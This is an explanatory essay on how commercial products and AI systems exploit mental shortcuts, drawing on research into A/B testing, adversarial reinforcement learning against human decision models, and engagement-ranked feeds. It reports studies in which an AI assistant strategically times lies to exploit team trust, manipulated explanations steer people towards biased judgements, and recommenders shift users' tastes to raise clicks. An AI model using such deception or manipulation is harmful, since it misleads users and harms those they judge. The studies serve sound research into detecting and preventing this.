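# How products are optimised to exploit mental shortcuts, and whether market competition rewards it

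## What are cost-saving biases, and what does it mean to exploit one?

People make most of their everyday decisions with heuristics, mental shortcuts that give a usable answer with little time or effort. Heuristics work well most of the time, but they fail in ways that other people can predict. A cost-saving bias is a predictable error that comes from using a heuristic to save time, attention or effort. A business can earn money from such errors without understanding any psychology. Online shops, social media feeds, advertisers and chatbot companies use automated tests to adjust their products, and a design can win a test by profiting from people's mistakes as well as by serving them well. Economists' models disagree about whether competition between firms removes such designs or spreads them.

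### Why people take shortcuts

Economic theory traditionally described a decision-maker who knows the options, can rank every outcome and calculates which option is best. Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), objected that there was no evidence that people do these calculations when making complex choices. He proposed treating limited computing power as a constraint on sensible decisions, much as an animal's top speed limits where it can go. For example, someone selling a house might set an acceptable price, say $15,000, and take the first offer that reaches it. This is reasonable if offers arrive one at a time and the seller must answer each before seeing the next. Simon later named this rule satisficing. It can greatly reduce the calculation needed. Simon roughly estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game allow about 10^24 legal continuations,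 but a player who looks only for clearly winning positions can get by with examining fewer than 100.

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, put the idea into a formula. Among all the heuristics *h* that a brain can carry out, the best one is

h* = the *h* that maximises E[utility of the result] − E[cost of thinking]

where E stands for the expected (average) value. The cost is an opportunity cost, since attention that goes into one decision is not available for the next. Nobody solves this equation before buying toothpaste, which would defeat the purpose. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that evolution, childhood development and experience have already solved it for most ordinary decisions, and left people with simple rules. They add that it is too early to know how closely real people come to the ideal.

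On their account, a person's heuristics can be optimal only relative to what that person has learned about the environment. This matters for commerce because if somebody redesigns the environment, a heuristic that used to work may stop working, and the person following it may not notice.

Five shortcuts turn up repeatedly in shops, feeds and chatbots:

- Accepting the default. Most people leave a new phone on the lock time and notification settings it came with.
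- Judging by the first price shown. A jacket at 120 euros looks cheap beside a crossed-out 200. Psychologists call this anchoring.
- Following the crowd. A traveller in a strange town picks the full restaurant over the empty one.
- Taking the immediate reward. One more episode tonight wins over sleep that will pay off tomorrow. Economists call this present bias.
- Trusting a fluent or friendly source. A patient believes the confident, kind doctor without looking anything up.

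All five shortcuts are often right. Full restaurants tend to be better, and whoever set the default may well have known more than the user. Costa and Halpern's *The behavioural science of online harm and manipulation* reports that people on phones click one of the first three search results more than 70% of the time, which works well as long as the search engine puts useful results on top. Trust in fluent sources has become more important with chatbots, which give a single confident answer instead of a list to compare. CFG's policy report *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* describes such tendencies as functional features of human minds, and notes that people respond socially to human-like software even when they know it is software.

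### What a shortcut is worth to a seller

Suppose that checking a monthly phone bill takes ten minutes, which the customer values at 3 euros. Five bills in a hundred contain a 20-euro overcharge, which she would find and get back if she checked. Checking therefore gains her 0.05 × 20 = 1 euro per bill on average and costs her 3. Never checking leaves her 2 euros per bill better off on average, so she is right not to check, even though she will sometimes pay an overcharge.

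Then the seller learns that nobody checks, and adds a small charge to every bill. If the honest errors continue, a check now recovers 1 euro on average plus the charge, so checking is worthwhile once the charge passes 2 euros. The seller can add a larger charge if it first fixes the honest errors in its billing system. It can then add 2.90 euros to every bill, which brings in 290,000 euros on 100,000 bills. The customer's average loss has gone from 1 euro to 2.90, but she is still better off not checking, because a check costs 3 euros.

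A seller can therefore exploit a sensible shortcut up to the amount it would cost the customer to stop using it. Making people more rational would not help, because the customer who pays the 2.90 is already behaving rationally.

That ceiling is only approximate. A customer who finds the charge once can expect it again next month, so a single check might save her 2.90 euros twelve times, or 34.80 euros a year. The trick therefore works better for one-off purchases or for charges that keep changing. On the other hand, the customer acts on beliefs about her bills that she formed when errors were honest. Until she or somebody she knows checks, the seller could overcharge her by 5 euros as easily as by 2.90.

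The arithmetic also holds only if people think harder when a mistake gets expensive, and if thinking harder helps. There is good evidence against this for some errors. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, in *Cognitive Biases* (2023), gave 1,236 college students in Nairobi a set of tasks that measure well-documented biases, including anchoring and base-rate neglect (ignoring how rare a disease is when interpreting a positive test). Some students could earn a bonus of $1.30 and others $130, which was more than a month's income for the typical participant. The larger bonus made students spend about 40% longer on the tasks, but it did not measurably change the error rate in five of the six, and across the tasks between 40% and 90% of answers were still wrong. Students improved a little on the other task, a short test of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. The experimental economists and students of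 the field whom the team had asked for predictions expected much larger improvements.

Enke and colleagues think that in the harder tasks people lacked the right way of looking at the problem, and that more effort could not supply it. Where that is so, the effort of thinking a problem through doesn't limit how much a seller can take. A hidden charge on a bill is different, because anyone who spends ten minutes looking will find it. Anchoring seems to fall somewhere in between, so calling it a *cost-saving* bias may be partly wrong. However, a lab session leaves out some things that help people in ordinary life, such as asking a friend or losing money on the same mistake twice.

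### Engagement, recommender systems and A/B tests

The seller in the example somehow found out that nobody checks. Online firms find out such things by recording engagement, which is the measured use of a product, such as clicks, shares, replies and time spent. Some of these signals reflect more thought than others. Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025) place them on a scale from impulsive to deliberative in *Better Feeds*, an expert report on platform design. Sharing a link without opening it is near the impulsive end, and filling out a survey is near the deliberative end. They acknowledge that the scale is rough, because someone who writes a very long comment may just be ranting.

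A recommender system is software that predicts how each user will respond to each item and ranks the items accordingly. On a large platform, it picks plausible candidates from perhaps billions of items, scores each one for this user at this moment, and ranks the highest scores first. In a simple system, the score is a weighted sum of predictions. If a click counts for 1 and a reply for 5, a post with a 10% chance of a click and a 2% chance of a reply scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. It ranks above a post with a 15% chance of a click and no chance of a reply, which scores 0.15.

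In an A/B test, a company shows different versions of a product to random groups of users and keeps the version that scores best. A shop might put the "Buy" button at the top of the page for half its visitors and at the bottom for the rest. Because visitors are assigned to a page at random, a large and steady difference in sales must come from the button's position. The shop learns which version sold more, but not why.

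### Exploitation and its neighbours

A design exploits a bias when it earns its maker more because people make mistakes, and leaves those people worse off by their own considered judgement. The 2.90-euro charge clearly qualifies, because it brings in money only because customers do not look, and no customer who looked would be glad to have paid it.

Honest persuasion also changes what people buy. If a phone company truthfully advertises better coverage, the customer would still buy after looking more closely, and the sale does not depend on a mistake.

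A helpful default relies on the same inertia as a harmful one. The standard example is the organ-donor form, where registrations depend heavily on which option applies to people who do nothing. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, treat this as a disputed case because the result may be good, but one can still object that the form bypasses people's reasoning. It is not exploitation by the definition above, as long as nobody profits from the inertia and the donors would agree on reflection. Many commercial designs are harder to classify. One-click buying saves time for some shoppers but leads others into purchases they did not want, according to the CMA's *Evidence review of Online Choice Architecture and consumer and competition harm* (2022), a survey of the research by Britain's competition regulator.

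Fraud depends on deceiving people about the facts, and it can catch careful people too. Exploiting a bias doesn't require a lie. The 2.90 euros can be accurately described on page four of the bill, which hardly anyone will read even though everyone could. In practice the two often mix. Costa and Halpern describe scam adverts that used the face of Martin Lewis, a British personal-finance journalist, to falsely claim that he endorsed dubious money-making schemes. The adverts worked because people ordinarily use the shortcut of trusting a familiar adviser. Dark patterns, which are interfaces that steer or obstruct users into doing things they would not otherwise choose, also range from merely annoying to plainly deceptive.

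### Who decides what a person really wants?

The phrase "by their own considered judgement" is the weakest part of the definition. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein faced the same difficulty in *Nudge*, where they recommend steering people towards better choices without forbidding any. Their stated aim, as quoted by the economist Robert Sugden, is to make choosers "better off, as judged by themselves". Sugden objected that the book switches between two readings of those words. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) granted some ambiguity and distinguished three cases: some people have a clear preference beforehand and only need help acting on it, others have a self-control problem, and in the remaining cases the nudge itself shapes the preference by which people later judge the outcome. Sugden (2017) stood by his objection and argued that the book would have been less persuasive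 if it had kept to either reading.

Collins's *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage* retells an example from Sugden's later work that illustrates the difficulty. Joe goes to a cafeteria and feels like eating whatever is at the front of the display, cake on some days and fruit on others. An imaginary SuperReasoner with Joe's tastes and feelings, but with perfect intelligence, memory and self-control, would also feel like eating whatever is at the front. If so, Joe has made no mistake, and he has no "true" preference that is independent of the display. A cafeteria that puts its most profitable cake in front is making money from Joe's suggestibility, but it is not obviously exploiting him.

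Costa and Halpern offer a more practical vocabulary. A first-order preference is what a person does in the moment of temptation. A second-order preference is what they would choose on reflection, away from the temptation, and a third-order preference is what people would choose after discussing it with others. "Considered judgement" roughly means the second-order preference. Moehring and colleagues use a similar standard when they ask platforms to aim for users' long-term value. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) takes this approach rather far, counting it as a small harm when a feed keeps somebody scrolling past the point where they wanted to stop and the laundry does not get done.

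Jonathan Stray, a computer scientist in the group behind *Better Feeds*, argues in the Tech Policy Press interview *Ranking content on signals other than user engagement* that somebody who returns to a product for months or years is probably getting something out of it. This seems right in that years of use are better evidence of value than a single click, but a habit the user regrets would produce the same pattern. This ambiguity matters little for the phone bill, because there is no plausible case that customers want the charge. It matters a lot for an evening of short videos, where learning people's considered judgement requires asking them or watching what they choose when the temptation is out of reach.

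### Does intent matter when software made the choice?

Many philosophers define manipulation by the manipulator's intent. According to Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories*, Robert Noggle holds that manipulators intend their victims to make a mistake. This definition is easy to apply if a manager thought up the 2.90-euro charge, but if software tried two hundred fee levels and kept the most profitable one, perhaps nobody intended a mistake.

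Carroll and colleagues separate incentive from intent. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises the score it receives in training. For example, a recommender system that maximises engagement might lead users into a very long video series because people who have already watched six parts feel they should finish, even if no designer planned this. Carroll and colleagues say a system has *intent* only when it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how a behaviour serves its objective. They make no claim about whether the system has an inner life, and they insist that designers stay responsible whether or not the system has intent.

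Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation requires carelessness, not malice. Someone manipulates another person by trying to influence them without caring whether the method shows them any reasons for the intended effect. The influence need not be hidden. In one of Klenk's cases, a marketing expert nearing 30 sees more and more adverts for baby products, knows why she is seeing them, and begins to doubt her decision not to plan for children. Carelessness fairly well describes a firm that keeps whichever version wins an A/B test. Klenk accepts that it also describes parents of small children and the designers of well-meant nudges, so it cannot by itself identify the harmful cases.

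The CMA sets intention aside when it classifies designs because their impact is often the same regardless. Defining exploitation by earnings and losses also leaves out intention, so it includes honest accidents, such as a confusing form that happens to sell people insurance they do not need. For judging blame, negligence, which *Manipulation and the AI Act* mentions as an alternative to intent, looks more useful. It depends on whether the firm could have foreseen the harm. A firm that tests only for revenue could have known beforehand that the result would not show whether the winning version was a better product or just made more money from customers' mistakes.

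## How can an automated optimiser find human weaknesses nobody told it about?

An ordinary A/B test can find a human weakness by accident if one version exploits it and scores higher as a result.

### Picking the best of 100 pages

Suppose a shop tests 100 versions of a page. Each version has a true value to users, V, which is how well it serves them by their own considered judgement, and a pull, P, which is the extra revenue it earns because a mental shortcut fails. The test measures only the sum, S = V + P. For simplicity, assume the test has so many visitors that chance doesn't affect the results, and that V and P each follow a bell curve centred on zero. The standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) is 1 for value and 2 for pull, so the pages differ more in how well they exploit people than in how good they are.

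If value and pull are independent, their variances add up to 1² + 2² = 5, and S has a standard deviation of √5 ≈ 2.236. The highest of 100 draws from a standard bell curve is about 2.51 on average, so the winning page scores about 2.51 × 2.236 ≈ 5.61 above the mean. Value accounts for one fifth of the variance and pull for four fifths, and they divide the winner's score in the same proportion:

- value of the winner ≈ 1/5 × 5.61 ≈ 1.12
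- pull of the winner ≈ 4/5 × 5.61 ≈ 4.49

Users are better off with this page than with an average one, but most of its lead comes from users' mistakes. If the shop could have tested for value directly, it would have found a page with a value of about 2.51.

Often the two will not be independent. A page that hides the delivery charge until the last step gains pull and loses value at the same time. Suppose the correlation is −0.6. The covariance is then −0.6 × 1 × 2 = −1.2, and the variance of S falls to 1 + 4 − 2.4 = 2.6. Its standard deviation is about 1.61, and the winner scores 2.51 × 1.61 ≈ 4.04. The split is now:

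- value of the winner ≈ (1 − 1.2)/2.6 × 4.04 ≈ −0.31
- pull of the winner ≈ (4 − 1.2)/2.6 × 4.04 ≈ 4.35

The shop would have served its users better by picking a page at random. Testing more pages makes the result worse, since the best of 1,000 would have a value of about −0.40.

The winner's value falls below average when the correlation between value and pull is below −0.5, which is minus the ratio of value's standard deviation to pull's. If pages differed more in value than in pull, no correlation could push the winner's value below average. So selecting pages by revenue is harmful only if exploitation can raise revenue a lot and also tends to make the product worse. The numbers above are invented.

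Selection also requires a person or a language model to write the 100 pages, and a developer can train the language model directly on audience reactions. Selection works poorly for long sequences of decisions. Even twenty yes-or-no decisions allow about a million combinations, too many to test one by one on live customers. Software can instead learn to predict how people will respond, then search for sequences that it predicts will work.

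### Training an adversary against a model of people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built a system of this kind in three steps.

1. They recorded people doing a task under ordinary conditions. They then fitted a recurrent neural network, which is a network with a memory of earlier inputs, to predict each person's next choice from what that person had done and experienced so far. The networks were tiny, with at most ten memory cells.
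2. They froze the network and trained a second program, the adversary, against it. They used reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries out actions and gradually shifts towards those that bring a higher total score. The adversary scored whenever the simulated person did what the researchers had specified. Its training ran to hundreds of thousands of steps, which would have been impractical with live participants.
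3. They let the trained adversary loose on new people. In two of the three tasks, the network stayed in the loop to keep track of each person's history, and the adversary used the network's internal state to pick its next move.

The adversary had only a goal, a set of permitted moves and a simulated person to train against, with no list of biases to work from.

The first task comes from a competition that Dan and Loewenstein (2019) launched in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* to find out whether mathematical models steer choices better than psychological principles do. A participant chooses between a left and a right square 100 times, and after each choice sees either a smiley face (worth one cent) or a sad face. Before each choice, the adversary sets which squares, if any, will pay out, and it must assign exactly 25 rewards to each side by the end of the game. One side is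 the target. The 157 people who played against the adversary picked the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards.

Dezfouli and colleagues worked out how the adversary did this by watching it play against the simulated person. It began by rewarding the target side on every turn. Once the person had settled there, it placed rewards on the other side when the person was unlikely to choose it, which used up the quota without the person noticing. It then gave fewer rewards on the target side, saving some for later, and briefly gave more whenever the person switched away. One simulated player tended to go back to the target straight after an unrewarded try on the other side, so the adversary put a reward on the other side at exactly that moment.

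These tactics were specific to human players. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of what each option is worth. That adversary got Q-learning to choose the target about 73% of the time, but got the network that imitated people to choose it only 58% of the time. The adversary trained for humans got Q-learning to choose the target only 55% of the time. So the method seems to find the weaknesses of whichever decision-maker supplied the data.

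### Causing mistakes and building trust

In the second, duller task, a shape appeared in each of 350 rounds, and the participant had to press the space bar for a common shape and do nothing for a rare one. Rare shapes made up 10% of the rounds. The adversary could only change the order of the shapes, and it received no information about how the person was doing. People made 9.5 errors on average with a random order and 11.7 with the adversary's order, an increase of about 23%. The adversary had moved the rare shapes towards the end, when people are more likely to make mistakes, but kept them spread out, because a cluster would have made people alert again.

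The third task was a trust game with ten rounds. In each round the participant, as investor, receives 20 units and hands over any part of them to a trustee, played by the adversary. The experimenter triples the amount, and the trustee decides how much to send back. One version of the adversary aimed to earn as much as possible. People invest more after a generous repayment, but every repayment reduces the trustee's earnings. This adversary repaid generously in the early rounds, up to 75% to people who had invested very little, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random.

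Confidence tricksters have long known this pattern. The shortcut behind it is sensible, because someone who has repaid well so far will usually keep doing so, unless they are choosing their repayments to create that expectation.

Dezfouli and colleagues used the same technique to train another trustee, but scored it on how equal the two players' total earnings were. If a participant invested 10 units, which became 30, this trustee typically returned about 30%, leaving both players with roughly 20. It could not equalise earnings when investments were very small, because someone who invests 4 units keeps 16, and the trustee has only 12 even if it returns nothing. So, like the profit-seeking trustee, it repaid generously early on to encourage larger investments, which let it even out the earnings. It produced a smaller gap in earnings than either the random or the profit-seeking trustee.

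### How much do these experiments prove?

These experiments show that the method works on people, in small artificial tasks that online workers played for cents. The effects vary a lot. Moving people from 50% to 70% is a large shift, while two extra errors in 350 rounds is a modest one, although in that task the adversary could change only the order of the shapes.

The adversary also did better against the simulated person than against real people. In the two-option task, the simulated person chose the target 76.4% of the time and real people 70%. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the participants who supplied the training data may have differed from those who played the adversary. They add that an adversary tends to push people into situations that never came up in the original data, where the network's predictions may be poor. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human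 and machine perception* reports a similar gap in vision, where image changes computed to fool a machine also shift human judgements, but far less than they shift the machine's. For experiment design, Dezfouli and colleagues propose testing on people, refitting the network to the new data and repeating. This is slow and expensive in a laboratory, but a platform with millions of daily users already collects the new data.

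It is also unclear how badly the participants fared. The best evidence comes from Dan and Loewenstein's competition, which used the same two-option task. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes a scheme entered in it. The people it steered collected about 25 of the 50 rewards on average, no more than they would have got by clicking at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly between the sides collected 28 and the rest 24.6, so being steered cost people around three cents.

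Shani-Narkiss and colleagues designed their entry by hand. They had a hunch that people are attracted to regular patterns, so the target side gave a reward on every second click, then on every third, fourth and fifth, and the pattern stopped whenever the participant tried the other side. People chose the target 69.8% of the time, about the same as with Dezfouli's adversary, although nobody has compared the two on the same participants. The hand-designed scheme beat all the other entries. Technion UK (2025), however, reports that the best schedule in the competition came from a mathematical model of choice called CATIE, which outperformed both intuition and Q-learning. The two accounts appear to conflict, probably because the Technion ranking covers only schedules fixed in advance, whereas the hand-designed scheme reacted to each choice.

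So a good psychologist can still match the machine, at least in a simple game. The advantage of the automated method is that it needs no psychologist, just records of behaviour and a score, and online companies have plenty of both.

### Assistants that mislead

Later experiments used tasks closer to ordinary work. In *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), 25 teams of three students played a trivia game with an AI assistant. In each of 25 rounds, the students answered a question, saw the assistant's answer, discussed it, and divided "influence points" among themselves and the assistant. The team's score was the number of points it had given to whoever was right. The assistant was honest and 75% accurate for the first ten rounds. For the last fifteen, it decided strategically when to lie. When it lied, it gave the same wrong answer as the student with the best record so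 far, so the lie looked like agreement between the two most credible members of the team.

The assistant needed a model of how trust rises and falls to time its lies. Musaffar and colleagues gave 12 teams an assistant that used a formula adapted from the psychological literature, in which trust grows with each success a person observes and shrinks with each failure. The other 13 teams had an assistant that used a neural network fitted to data from the game. The assistant with the network lowered the teams' scores (p < 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce such a difference less than 1% of the time). The assistant with the formula also lowered them, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). The learned model worked better than the psychological one here, unlike in the two-option game. Musaffar and colleagues suspect that the formula was too simple, because it bases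 trust on accuracy and ignores people's biases.

Any assistant that started giving wrong answers would have done some of the damage, so the difference between the two versions is better evidence of the learned model's power than the drop in scores. That comparison is based on a dozen teams per version. The students gave the assistant's answers fewer and fewer points as the lies accumulated, but Musaffar and colleagues conclude that this happened only after significant harm. The game also helped the students by revealing the correct answer after every round, which rarely happens with real advice.

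Li and Yin's 2024 paper, *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, describes an experiment that changed the explanations shown with an AI's recommendations but not the recommendations themselves. Participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, whether a text was politically biased, or whether a text was toxic. They saw an AI prediction and an explanation listing how much each feature, such as age or occupation, had counted for or against it. Li and Yin first collected decisions from 272 people and used them to train a small network to predict how somebody would respond to a given case, prediction and explanation. They then adjusted the numbers in the explanation until the network predicted the decision they wanted. The altered explanation still had to support the AI's recommendation, so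 that it would not look absurd.

In the hostile version, Li and Yin aimed for biased decisions, such as judging that men earn more than $50,000 and women do not, or that Black defendants will reoffend and white ones will not. They measured fairness by the gap between groups in the rate of wrong "yes" answers and the gap in the rate of wrong "no" answers. People who saw the altered explanations made significantly less fair decisions than people who saw ordinary ones, as measured by wrong "yes" answers in the income and reoffending tasks and by wrong "no" answers in the political-bias task. The effect in the toxicity task was only marginally significant. Participants rated the altered explanations just as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the ordinary ones.

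Their network predicted only 65% to 79% of decisions correctly, in tasks with two possible answers. An optimiser can apparently influence people without understanding them well, as long as its predictions are right often enough. The harm here also differs from that in the phone bill and trust game examples, because it would fall on the defendants and job-holders being judged, while the person making the mistake loses nothing.

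Li and Yin also ran a helpful version, in which they combined human judgements with the AI's predictions to estimate the right answer, then adjusted the explanations to lead people towards it. Accuracy rose significantly in three of the four tasks. The exception was toxicity, where people already got more than 80% right. Participants did not notice these changes either, which suggests that users may not be able to tell helpful steering from harmful steering.

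### When it pays to change what people like

The systems described so far took people's tastes and habits as given. A recommender system can learn to change them if its developers train it for engagement over weeks or months instead of for the next click. Some people are easier to keep engaged than others, so the system can raise its long-run score by making its users more like those people.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) simulates a system that recommends political news. One simulated user clicks on 40% of left-wing posts, 10% of centrist posts and 10% of right-wing posts. Over 30 recommendations, a system that always shows left-wing posts can expect 0.4 × 30 = 12 clicks. Suppose (the figure is invented) that seeing ten right-wing posts would annoy the user into clicking on 70% of left-wing posts afterwards. Showing those ten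 first gives 10 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.7 = 15 expected clicks. A system that maximises total clicks would do this, but one that maximises only the next click never would, because a right-wing post initially gets 0.3 fewer clicks on average than a left-wing one.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. By their definition, a system exploits user tampering if it sometimes recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend in a world where recommendations could not affect people's later tastes. This test is useful because it does not depend on what the system intends, but it is hard to apply outside a simulation because no such world exists for comparison.

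A Q-learning system trained on five simulated users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, developed a three-phase routine for the partisan users. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying the user's side, the second quarter showing mostly posts from the opposing side, and the second half showing posts from the user's own side, which the user now clicked on more often. It did not use this routine on the centrist, because nothing it showed could shift that user's tastes. The routine also appeared with users who were not part of its training.

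There are two reasons for caution. Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their simulated users, citing experiments in which exposure to opposing views made people more partisan, so the simulation doesn't show how strong the effect really is. The tampering also gained very little. A crude strategy that recommended at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned about as many clicks. A company could therefore have avoided the problem with almost no loss of clicks, yet training repeatedly produced the polarising strategy.

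In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) found a larger gain. Their simulated users drift towards tastes that they expect the feed to satisfy, an idea borrowed from economics. Users with certain tastes also choose more predictably, which makes them easier to please. The long-run system moved almost everyone towards one such set of tastes. Carroll and colleagues then scored the items users had chosen against three sets of tastes: those the users had at the time, those they had started with, and those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

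| Recommender | Tastes at the time (engagement) | Starting tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises the long run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long run, with penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run system's recommendations were worth roughly nothing when judged by the tastes users started with, even though it looks like the best of the three products on engagement alone. The short-sighted system shifted tastes in the same direction, though less, so banning long-run training would not entirely remove the problem.

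The version with the penalty was credited with doing well on all three measures. Its engagement was about 30% lower than that of the unpenalised long-run system. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but any company that depends on advertising would notice it. In another run, they trained the systems against a model of users fitted only to past choices, much as Dezfouli and colleagues had done, and got similar results. A company could therefore use its existing logs to estimate how a new algorithm would change people before releasing it, or to train an algorithm that changes them on purpose.

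Deciding which changes of taste should count against a system is harder. People develop new interests all the time, often because of a recommendation. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of a user who becomes interested in politics of their own accord. A system that judged everything by the user's original tastes would keep withholding political news. Carroll and colleagues use random recommendations to approximate how tastes would develop naturally, and admit that this will sometimes penalise harmless changes.

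The evidence that recommenders shift users' tastes for gain comes mostly from simulations, and Carroll and colleagues chose a setting where the incentive to do this would show. They wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much recommenders manipulate preferences in practice. To measure it, a platform would have to randomly assign users to different algorithms and track their tastes for months, which is much harder than auditing which posts a real feed ranks highest.

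## What do feeds ranked by engagement select for?

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes how Twitter (now X) ranked tweets in April 2023. Twitter's software predicted ten kinds of engagement for each user and tweet, including whether the user would retweet it, reply to it, watch an embedded video or spend at least two minutes on it. TikTok's system reportedly worked similarly in 2021, predicting how long somebody would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment.

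### How a changed weight reverses a ranking

The score is a weighted sum of such predictions, and the company picks the weights:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(share) + w₃ × P(long view) + w₄ × P(reply)

Suppose the software has to rank two posts for one user. The first is a guide to remortgaging a house, and the second is an insult aimed at supporters of a political party.

| | Weight | Mortgage guide | Insult |
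|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 10% | 4% |
| Share | 2 | 3% | 2% |
| Long view | 1 | 8% | 5% |
| Reply | 2 or 27 | 0.5% | 3% |
| **Score if a reply counts 2** | | **0.25** | **0.19** |
| **Score if a reply counts 27** | | **0.375** | **0.94** |

The order reverses once a reply counts for more than 4.4 likes, even though the user's predicted behaviour doesn't change. Most of these numbers are invented, but the 27 is real. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) takes it from documentation that Twitter published with its code in 2023, where a predicted reply counts for up to 27 times as much as a predicted like.

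A manager could choose a high reply weight to encourage conversation and end up promoting insults. Something like this seems to have happened at X. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* quotes Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product. Bier wrote in August 2026 that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to ragebait (posts that provoke anger to get a reaction), and that the company knew angry replies were causing people to see more of it. Bier added that X had recently multiplied the reply predictor by 15 for posts by friends, and that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude. The Engadget reporter saw no such improvement in their own feed, though neither observation is a proper test.

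### How more use can mean less value

A company that wants its users to be happy can still misjudge what they want if it relies on how much they use the product. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, while the guest is hoping that somebody will take the bowl away.

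In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. Each post has a probability *p*, which they call moreishness, of tempting the impulsive self, in which case the user goes on to the next post without thinking. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self gets an average value *v* from each post until it has had enough, and after each post there is a probability *q* that it still wants more. For each post, the user also gives up *W*, the value of whatever else they could be doing.

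A session therefore has two parts. The first lasts 1/(1 − q) posts on average, and each is worth v − W. By then the reflective self is done, but the user leaves only when a post fails to tempt the impulsive self. That takes another p/(1 − p) posts on average, each of which costs W and brings nothing. Adding the parts gives

expected value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

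With v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, the first part lasts ten posts and is worth 5. Now let the company make its posts more and more moreish:

| Moreishness *p* | Posts per visit | Value of a visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | would be −4 |

A company that measures only session length sees it rise steadily to 15 posts, and then the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues think this may be why the people who publicly delete their accounts are often the heaviest users.

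Suppose the company had instead left moreishness at zero and found more interesting posts, so that the reflective self wanted 14 of them. Visits would again last 14 posts, but each would be worth 7 instead of 1. The company can't tell from session lengths alone which of these changes it has made.

Moreishness isn't always bad, because tempting posts may also be better. If v rises by 0.4 for every unit of p in the example, a visit is worth most at p = 0.5, when it lasts 11 posts and is worth 6. The longest visits last about 18.6 posts and are worth nothing. So value rises with engagement up to a point and then falls, and the company has no obvious way of knowing whether it has passed that point.

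The reflective self in this model is sophisticated, meaning that it foresees how long the impulsive self will keep scrolling and opens the app only if the visit is worthwhile overall. A naive user who expected to stop after ten posts would keep opening the app even at p = 0.9 and lose 4 on every visit.

*Digital Addiction* (2022) estimates that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song reached this figure by fitting an economic model to the results of an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. They paid some participants, chosen at random, to cut down on social media and similar apps for three weeks. They also gave some participants a tool for setting daily time limits on their own future use. The paid participants still used the apps less after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is partly a habit. Those with the tool cut their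 use by about 16%, although nobody paid them to. This is hard to explain unless they expected to use their phones more than they wanted to.

The 31% estimate depends on the model as well as the data, and it covers all the reasons people overuse these apps, including ones unrelated to ranking. If it is right, people with perfect self-control would still keep more than two thirds of their use.

### The audit of Twitter

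Ranking matters if it systematically picks posts that people would not choose on reflection. A theory from William Brady and colleagues, which Milli and colleagues set out to test, gives one reason to expect this. In this theory, people learn from each other by paying special attention to information that is prestigious, moral, emotional or about their own group. This shortcut may have been useful for most of human history, but a feed ranked by engagement will supply whatever triggers it.

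Angry tweets might also get attention because people choose to follow angry accounts. To separate this from the effect of ranking, Milli and colleagues compared two feeds for the same person. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension and took part 1,730 times in total. Each time, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then went through all the tweets in random order, rating the author's emotions and their own, and saying whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

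The table gives the main differences between the algorithm's tweets and the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would mean that the average tweet from the algorithm was angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. Milli and colleagues found that the algorithm's tweets were also more partisan and more hostile towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Political tweets from the algorithm left readers thinking worse of their opponents (by 0.17) and slightly better of their own side (by 0.08). Readers felt every emotion measured more strongly, including anger and happiness. The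 researchers had expected the algorithm to make people happier and less angry, since platforms test their rankings partly on whether users come back.

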